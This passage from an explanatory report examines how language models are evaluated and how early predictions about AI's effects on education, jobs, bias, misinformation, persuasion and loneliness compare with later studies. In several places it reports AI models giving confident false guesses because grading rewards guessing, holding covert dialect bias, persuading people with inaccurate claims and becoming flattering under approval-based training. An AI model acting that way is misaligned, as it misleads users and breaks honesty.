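where R is a model's rating. A gap of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes. Because each model has a single score, the method can also compare models that never met.

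Leading models often have very close scores. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1522, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. With a four-point lead, a model is expected to win 50.6% of the votes against its rival, and the ranking counts such a gap as a tie. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 24th place, had 1485 points, so the leader should beat it only about 56% of the time.

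Voters tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. Arena therefore estimates how much length, headers, lists and bold text affect votes, and adjusts the ratings. This style control has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Suppose a wordy model wins 57% of its votes against a concise one, which gives it a 49-point lead. If its style accounts for 60 points, the concise model comes out 11 points ahead. The adjustment can be unfair to a model whose longer answers are more useful.

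A single rating also can't describe every matchup. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the relationship between ratings and votes changes when two models give similar answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* argues that raters have also become more demanding, which would make it misleading to compare the share of "both are bad" votes from different years.

Companies can also tune their models to an arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies had tested many private versions and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, roughly the same as the 19-point gap between first and fourth place in the November ranking.

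The same study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Training on even a limited amount of such data produced relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. Some of that gain may be useful to users, since the prompts come from the public, but it doesn't show that the model improved as much on other tasks.

### AI judges as tests

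A language model can replace human voters, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the tests of Rufus-Air. An AI judge's biases about the position and length of answers can then distort the results, as they can in training.

Developers can overfit to a judge model even if they never train on its scores. If they try 20 versions of a model and release the one the judge rates highest, they have selected for the judge's mistakes as well as for quality. It is safer to choose the version with one judge, then check it with another judge and a sample of human comparisons.

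### Crediting a gain to a stage

Developers find out what a training stage contributed by giving the same tests to the checkpoints before and after it, with the same prompts, settings and grader. Ouyang and colleagues compared every version with the same baseline. Labelers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with example prompts higher, the instruction-tuned version higher still, and the version trained with reinforcement learning highest.

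On Arena's scale, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 is a lead of about 300 points, and its 71% win rate against the prompted version of GPT-3 is a lead of about 155. Good examples in the prompt therefore closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Without the prompted version in the comparison, readers would have attributed the whole gap to training.

A small gain in a test score may be due to chance. Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly before a training stage and 365 after it, because it gets 40 new questions right and 25 old ones wrong. If each of those 65 changes were equally likely to go either way, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time. Repeating the test helps to show whether the gain is real.

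A real gain from one training stage may still depend on earlier stages. For example, reinforcement learning might raise a mathematics score only because instruction tuning had already taught the model to write answers a program could read. To find out whether a stage is necessary, the developer has to leave it out and run the later ones again. The tests should also cover skills the stage wasn't meant to change, because training can make them worse, as when InstructGPT's reinforcement learning lowered some reading scores.

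Test questions that leak into the training data can lead researchers to credit the wrong training stage for a model's ability. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions, but its midtraining text contains a fifth of the questions with their answers. If it memorizes those answers and still solves 60% of the other questions, it will score 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68%, and midtraining will seem to have improved its ability by 8 percentage points.

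Outsiders usually can't check whether test questions have leaked into a company's training text, so some test makers keep their questions private. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, gave private test sets more weight in its index "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because leading models had reached its ceiling. By late October, tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). However, other researchers can't check private questions for mistakes.

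### Why tests reward guessing

Many tests count only correct answers, so a model can score higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Their explanation begins with pretraining. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a well-calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

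Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual grading discourages it. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. For the other 40, the first answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 4 right. The second scores 64 and the first 60, although the second also gave 36 false answers. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer with invented content.

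Preference training can add to the problem because reward models tend to favor confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that AI judges make this worse.

Kalai and colleagues' case for blaming the tests rests on a proof that guessing is the best strategy under this grading. They don't measure how much benchmark scores influenced any model's training. Training can also discourage guessing, as it did for InstructGPT, whose labelers rewarded admissions of uncertainty. When the prompt told the model to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, it tended to give uninformative answers instead of confident false ones.

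Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, so the cautious model in the example still scores 60, but the guessing one falls to 28. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and even an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses a point on average.

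### Guessing in late 2026

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 private factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including any it declined to answer, so it isn't the share of all answers that are false.

In November 2026, this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, it was 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

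Out of every 100 questions, Carbon answered 58 correctly, gave about 5 wrong answers and declined to answer about 37. A model with the same accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would give about 25 wrong answers. Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model tested, and Carbon was more accurate than Argon but also guessed more.

Artificial Analysis's index now discourages guessing. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the index and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%. With these weights, if a model gets 1,800 questions right and declines the other 1,200, answering one more would raise its expected score only if the answer had more than about a 56% chance of being right.

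### Consistency

A model that can do a task may still fail it some of the time. If it succeeds on 97% of attempts and its errors are independent, it will succeed ten times in a row only 74% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

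The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The same model can therefore be unusually consistent on easy tasks and still guess often when it doesn't know a fact.

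Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less on questions about images than on text. The team built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had already got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

High scores on standard tests also don't guarantee good work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

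### Choosing a test

| Question | Suitable test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do people prefer the new version? | Blind comparisons on prompts from new customers | Errors that raters can't detect |
| How does it compare with other companies' models? | A public arena with style control | Private testing and tuning to voters |
| Which stage caused a gain? | The same tests before and after each stage | Noise, leaks and dependence on earlier stages |
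| Can it solve a kind of problem? | Private questions with known answers | Faulty questions that outsiders can't see |
| Does it admit when it doesn't know? | Factual questions that penalize wrong answers | Looking at the guessing rate without accuracy |
| Does it flatter users? | The same question with and without the user's opinion | Counting justified agreement as flattery |
| Does it succeed every time? | Repeated attempts at close variants | Reporting only the best attempt |
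| Can it do a particular job? | Real tasks graded by people who do that job | A small or unusual set of tasks |

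## What early surveys said about education and work, and what was found later

Within months of ChatGPT's release, researchers began publishing surveys that explained how it worked and predicted its effects on society. *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research and Perspective Towards the Future* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023) covered 194 preprints that mentioned ChatGPT by 1 April 2023. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ChatGPT's uses in education, medicine and other fields. *Exploring ChatGPT and its impact on society* (Haque and Li, 2024) described training in three stages (pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF), then listed social effects, starting with education and jobs.

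### How much weight the surveys deserve

When these surveys appeared, there was little evidence about long-term ChatGPT users, and most available studies tested what the model could do. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which its short physics essays scored 71%, equal to the module average, and another in which it passed four law exams with about a C+. These results show that a student could pass by handing in the model's work, but not how many students do so or whether law firms will hire fewer people.

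Haque and Li collected no data on social effects. They mostly list things ChatGPT "could" or "may" do and cite other articles in support. Such claims are hard to prove wrong, so a fairer test is whether the effects have turned out to be common or large.

Their article also contains technical mistakes. It describes GPT-3.5 as a stack of transformer encoders, although GPT models are decoder-only. It lists Google's BERT model as having 340 billion parameters instead of 340 million. One sentence calls GPT-3 one of the largest models "as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2022", which is how chatbots refer to the end of their training data, so a chatbot may have written part of the text. Zhang and colleagues correctly describe GPT as a decoder but treat GPT-4 and ChatGPT Plus, a paid subscription, as the same thing.

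A wrong parameter count doesn't make a prediction about schools wrong. But if nobody caught errors this simple, readers shouldn't assume that anyone checked the social claims more carefully, and should judge each one by the evidence given for it.

### Tutoring at any hour

Haque and Li expected ChatGPT to explain difficult subjects and help with homework outside school hours. A model can tutor well under good conditions. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

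Four larger randomized trials tested AI in real courses: Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026); Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026); Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (2026); and Li, Bray and colleagues' *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

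| Trial | Students and duration | What the AI group used | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, 8 weeks | Gemini in half of mathematics lessons | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD on a mathematics test |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools in Tennessee, 2 years | Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor | Usual remedial teaching, including other software | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per year in mathematics |
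| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates at a US university, through to final grades | A tutor built into the course | Sections without the tutor | −0.37 SD in grades within the same course |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities, measured over full terms | Tools designed by each instructor | Classes that got their tools at least a term later | +0.32 SD on supervised exams |

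The results differ partly because some students used the AI more than others. In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced each topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion. In these classes, 69% of students used Gemini for at least 12 hours. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried the tutor, but a typical student wrote to it on only about one practice day in three. Students mostly sent bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts. Their gains were about what Khan Academy produces without AI, so the tutor may have added little.

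Students left to themselves may not use an AI tutor at all. In the two trials described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the elementary students assigned to use an AI reading platform on their own never did, even though their schools had set aside time for it.

The results also depend on what teaching and tools students would otherwise have had. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, while the comparison students in Tennessee already had small-group teaching and practice software. The Sierra Leone trial couldn't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the devices and lesson structure that came with it. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and scored the tests.

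Stronger students in Sierra Leone gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) for a student who started one SD above average, and 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below.

The prediction about tutoring was therefore partly correct. AI tutors can help students learn, but students won't necessarily use one just because it is available around the clock, and those who most need help may benefit least.

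### Shallower learning

The surveys' warnings about education all stem partly from the fear that students will rely on the model instead of thinking for themselves. Haque and Li expected this to weaken students' critical thinking, problem solving and writing.

The clearest support comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practiced mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. They scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. For another group, as Tech & Learning explains, the researchers told the model not to give away answers. These students scored 127% higher in practice than the students without AI, and about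 the same on the exam. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning with either tutor.

Unrestricted AI help can work better than restricted help, though. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students either a textbook alone or a textbook with an AI tutor, which some could use freely and others only after reading by themselves. AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.23 SD, and students with free access did better than those with restricted access. These university students had a financial reason to do well on the exam, so they may have been less inclined to let the tutor do the work.

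The timing of help may matter as well. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students and gave some of them AI support after they made mistakes. The support made their next attempt more likely to be right. A week later, the most encouraging results came from students who also had to master each exercise before moving on, but even those gains were marginally significant.

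The negative result from Liu, Sweet and colleagues is harder to explain. According to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), only 15% of students in the study used the tutor. If that means 15% of those with access, and the tutor affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD to produce the average drop of 0.37 SD. If it means 15% of everyone in the trial, and half of them had access, users' grades would still have had to fall by more than 1.2 SD. Both drops are implausibly large. Other differences between the sections, or a change in how people taught and studied once a tutor was available, could have contributed. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD and was not statistically significant. The University of Maryland, which built the tutor, has held off on offering it more widely.

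Li and colleagues think their trial had a better result because instructors designed tools for their own classes. The instructors made practice questions, role-playing exercises and coaches that asked questions before giving answers. This explanation is plausible, but no class in the trial received a standard chatbot, so the trial couldn't test whether the instructors' tools worked better than one. The other university study also used a different measure, final grades, which can include homework. Li and colleagues counted only supervised exams where students couldn't use AI, a restriction they added after registering their plan. Their estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59 SD.

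Later evidence partly supports the claim about shallower learning. A chatbot that gives students the answers can leave them knowing less, but several trials found that chatbots designed differently left students knowing more. The longest of these trials lasted two years and measured mathematics scores, so the effect of many years' use on critical thinking cannot yet be measured.

### Less contact with teachers

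Haque and Li also warned that students might talk to ChatGPT instead of their teachers and classmates. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that access to the tutor lowered participation in the university's online learning system by 0.90 SD. That is a large drop, but it doesn't necessarily mean students talked less to other people, since they can use such a system alone and talk to teachers outside it.

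Li and colleagues found no clear change in engagement, which they measured by attendance, completed work or online activity, depending on the class. In interviews, about a quarter of the 25 instructors mentioned changes in how students sought human help. One reported fewer emails about course logistics and fewer visits during office hours.

AI can also change what teachers do. Haque and Li recommended it for preparing quizzes and lesson materials. FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes a randomized trial in which students felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI assistant. Students of teachers who were already weaker also scored lower on final exams. Alp Sungu, the study's lead author, suggested teachers might be using AI "as a crutch".

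The evidence partly supports the warning, since some students replace human help with AI. But nobody has shown a general decline in contact with teachers, and the successful lessons in Sierra Leone depended on teachers throughout.

### Cheating

The surveys were right that ChatGPT would make cheating easier. Zhang and colleagues cite a poll by Study.com, an online course company, in which 89% of the students said they had used ChatGPT for homework and more than half said they had used it for essays. However, using it for homework isn't always cheating, and a company's poll from the first months after release is weak evidence of how behavior changed.

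Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues (2024) surveyed students at three US high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. The share who admitted to cheating stayed about the same. Students may have replaced one method with another, or some may not have admitted what they did.

Grades provide indirect evidence of how many students used AI to do their work, because widespread use should have raised grades most in courses with little supervised assessment. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) estimated that grades rose only 0.01 points more in courses graded entirely on unsupervised work than in courses with no unsupervised work. The study could rule out a difference above 0.084 points, which is less than a third of the gap between a B and a B+. At another university, Chirikov (2026) found an increase of 0.12 points when comparing courses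 by how much writing or coding they required. Neither figure measures the rate of cheating, because permitted help can also raise grades and instructors can respond by grading more strictly.

Later evidence supports the prediction that cheating would become easier, but an increase in the total amount of cheating can't yet be measured. The problem was serious enough that Li and colleagues left ten classes out of their exam analysis because they couldn't be sure that students had worked without AI.

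### What "300 million jobs" meant

Haque and Li predicted that workers in customer service, data entry and technical assistance might lose their jobs. They cited a Goldman Sachs report for the claim that AI could affect 300 million full-time jobs.

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who wrote the 2023 report, had estimated that AI might be able to automate work equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four people, that would count as one job even if all four stayed employed, so the figure was not a forecast of unemployment. For the United States, they assumed that AI would replace 7% of workers, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. They also expected new jobs to appear and global output to rise by 7%.

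The other widely repeated number came from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. They called a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality of the work. People and GPT-4 judged the tasks from written descriptions. One of the study's measures gives full weight to tasks that a language model could speed up directly and half weight to those that would need additional software. An occupation with 20 tasks, four of the first kind and eight of the second, would have an exposure of (4 + 0.5 × 8)/20, or 40%.

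If 40% of a 40-hour week goes to exposed tasks, and all of them then take half as long, the same work takes 32 hours. An employer could cut staff by a fifth, or keep everyone and produce 25% more. We can't predict which will happen from exposure alone, because that depends on demand, costs and whether people adopt the technology.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and that 19% could have at least half affected. Zhang and colleagues repeated these numbers but wrote that the tasks "will be impacted", rather than that they could be. They also took the higher exposure of well-paid occupations to mean a higher risk of replacement, but exposure as Eloundou and colleagues defined it doesn't necessarily mean that.

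### Productivity in experiments and at work

Haque and Li's expectation that ChatGPT would save time has held up for many tasks. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing assignments. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, and new or less skilled agents resolved 34% more.

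AI can also make work worse or slower. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested 758 consultants and found that GPT-4 helped with a range of product-development tasks. But consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer to a business problem chosen to be beyond the model's abilities. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them 20% faster.

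In February 2026, METR said AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, so the earlier slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. METR's new experiment couldn't measure the gain reliably because many participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Large gains on single tasks can become small gains over a whole job. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they report that users saved about 3% of their working time on average. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The predicted productivity gains have appeared in many tasks, but in Denmark they had not yet led to noticeably higher pay.

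### Displacement and young workers

The Danish results suggest that ChatGPT did not quickly displace large numbers of workers. An October 2025 analysis by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution also found no clear disruption in the US labor market 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and some of that change had begun before ChatGPT.

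However, losses in a small group may not show up in an average. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people used AI mainly to automate work, and pay changed little.

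Both US findings could be right. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of all workers, a 13% drop in their employment would reduce total employment by 0.26%, which would be hard to see in national figures.

The cause is harder to establish, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms and found that the pattern remained when they left out technology companies. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) also found that US firms adopting generative AI employed fewer junior workers than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer. But the adopting firms may have had other reasons to change their hiring.

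In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, but they found tentative signs that young people were less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations. Hiring can fall without a matching rise in unemployment because a graduate who does not get a first programming job may find other work or stay in education.

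These studies do not support the claim that AI has displaced workers broadly. The best-supported part of the claim is that there are fewer openings for young workers in some occupations exposed to AI, although how much of the decline is due to AI remains disputed. Most of the data come from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show the effect of the much more capable models released during 2026.

### A skills gap and new jobs

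Haque and Li predicted that people with the skills to work with AI would earn more while others fell behind. Job advertisements provide some support for this. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, found in 2025 that jobs asking for AI skills paid 56% more than others in the same occupations. But people with those skills may also have other abilities that employers value, which could explain some of the difference.

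Some experiments found the opposite pattern within a job. The assistant for customer-support agents helped beginners most, apparently by passing on methods that the best agents already used. But when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser, those who had been doing well improved and those who had been struggling did worse. This may be because the support agents could follow a suggested reply, while the business owners had to judge which advice was worth taking.

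A pay gap may also grow even if AI narrows differences in performance. If companies hire fewer beginners, the people who would gain most from an assistant may never use one at work. Advertised pay partly supports the skills-gap claim, but the effect on overall inequality cannot yet be measured.

The claim that AI would create new work has been borne out, including by the ranking and writing that OpenAI's labelers did for InstructGPT. In the Danish study, about 8% of workers reported new tasks because of chatbots, including some who didn't use the tools themselves. Teachers, for example, now spend time checking whether students wrote their own homework. However, new tasks within existing jobs don't count as new jobs, and it is not yet possible to measure whether new jobs will make up for those lost.

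## What early surveys said about bias, falsehood, isolation, privacy and energy

Haque and Li also expected ChatGPT to repeat social prejudice, spread false information, isolate people who relied on it, endanger their privacy and use a lot of electricity. Other researchers have since measured some of these effects.

### Bias

Haque and Li warned that ChatGPT could give racist, sexist or homophobic answers because web text contains prejudice and underrepresents some groups. If so, the bias comes from pretraining, and later training might remove it or only stop the model from expressing it openly.

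OpenAI has some evidence that reinforcement learning reduces harmful stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers, though the company was assessing its own product. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues sent ChatGPT the same requests under different users' names and had another model check the answers for such stereotypes. Fewer than 1% of the differences between answers reflected one, and reinforcement learning had made these differences less common.

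In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback had reduced models' open stereotypes about Black people but not their hidden ones. They gave models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the speaker. Models trained with human feedback gave mostly positive descriptions when asked openly about Black people, but strongly negative ones when dialect was the only clue. In an invented murder trial, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who didn't.

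The way people give feedback may explain this. A labeler who compares two answers can easily spot an insult, but can't tell from a single answer that the same résumé would have scored higher under another name. Such differences show up only across many answers, so ordinary comparisons do little to train the reward model to penalize them.

Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) tested for these differences using about 361,000 invented résumés and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower. These gaps would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The preference for women suggests that models don't simply reproduce the prejudices in older text.

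The evidence supports the claim about bias, although openly prejudiced answers are now much rarer than the warning suggested. These audits cover models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models need separate audits.

### Errors that mislead people who ask in good faith

Haque and Li also warned about false answers that sound plausible. Such errors can begin in pretraining, when the training data contains too little text about a fact, and later training can encourage confident guesses.

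In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union report on a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing faults in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The broadcasters compete with these products for readers. Some errors may also have come from the search tools the assistants used rather than from the models.

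Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their views with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to argue against the theories. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The evidence therefore supports the claim that chatbots give many users false information, but doesn't show whether people are now less well informed overall.

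### Persuading people on purpose

Haque and Li's larger fear was that people would use ChatGPT to manipulate public opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a model persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much each change added to the models' effect on opinion.

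| Change | Added effect, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much pretraining compute | +1.6 |
| Instruction tuning of open models on 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant |
| A reward model that picked the best of at least 12 replies from open models | +2.3 |
| A prompt to provide facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 |

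Training after pretraining could affect persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about the stages. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of better and worse arguments, using a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the pair's log ratios instead of always widening it. Each of 835 Americans read texts on ten issues from one version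 of the model, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations, and training on the pairs added only 0.03.

The two experiments used preferences differently. Dalmiere and colleagues trained on a fixed set of arguments, while the reward model in the British study learned from 56,283 conversations and chose among new replies at every turn. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones in the American experiment, though larger studies have found clear effects from similar models. The American experiment is therefore weak evidence that preference training can't make a model more persuasive.

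Current models are more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models moved opinion by 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters improved to 9.7 after practicing against the AI. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over these coached debaters disappeared.

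Participants could hardly tell whether those claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied. But most of the effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team contacted again, usually about ten months later. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, which would be hard for a real campaign to arrange.

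### Deliberate campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that spread further than most. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point scale of impact. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above 1 or 2. OpenAI gave an earlier campaign the lowest rating because it stayed on one platform, where most of its posts got little or no response.

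The Russian group ran a supposed research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and they produced most of the center's material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They also used it to write updates for their bosses (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). In one fake recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

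The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and midsize outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Its comments on social media attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI said both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

A high rating means that a campaign's material spread widely, but not that it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI can also count only the campaigns it detects among its own users. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda but treats its effect on public opinion as an open question. Haque and Li were right that people would use chatbots for propaganda, but nobody has shown that such campaigns have moved public opinion on a large scale.

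### Isolation and distress

Haque and Li thought people might become addicted to ChatGPT and withdraw from others. No single training stage would cause this, but rewarding a model for users' approval can make it more flattering, which may make it harder for some people to stop using the model.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT that assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They used text or one of two voice modes, and discussed personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or other outside events could explain both changes.

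People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers took their starting levels into account. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so someone who was becoming lonelier for another reason might have turned to the chatbot more. The comparisons between assigned groups are better evidence of cause, and their results were mixed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than freely chosen topics did.

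Two studies included control groups that didn't talk to a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot over a week. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, although it was lower after chatbot sessions on most days. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships.

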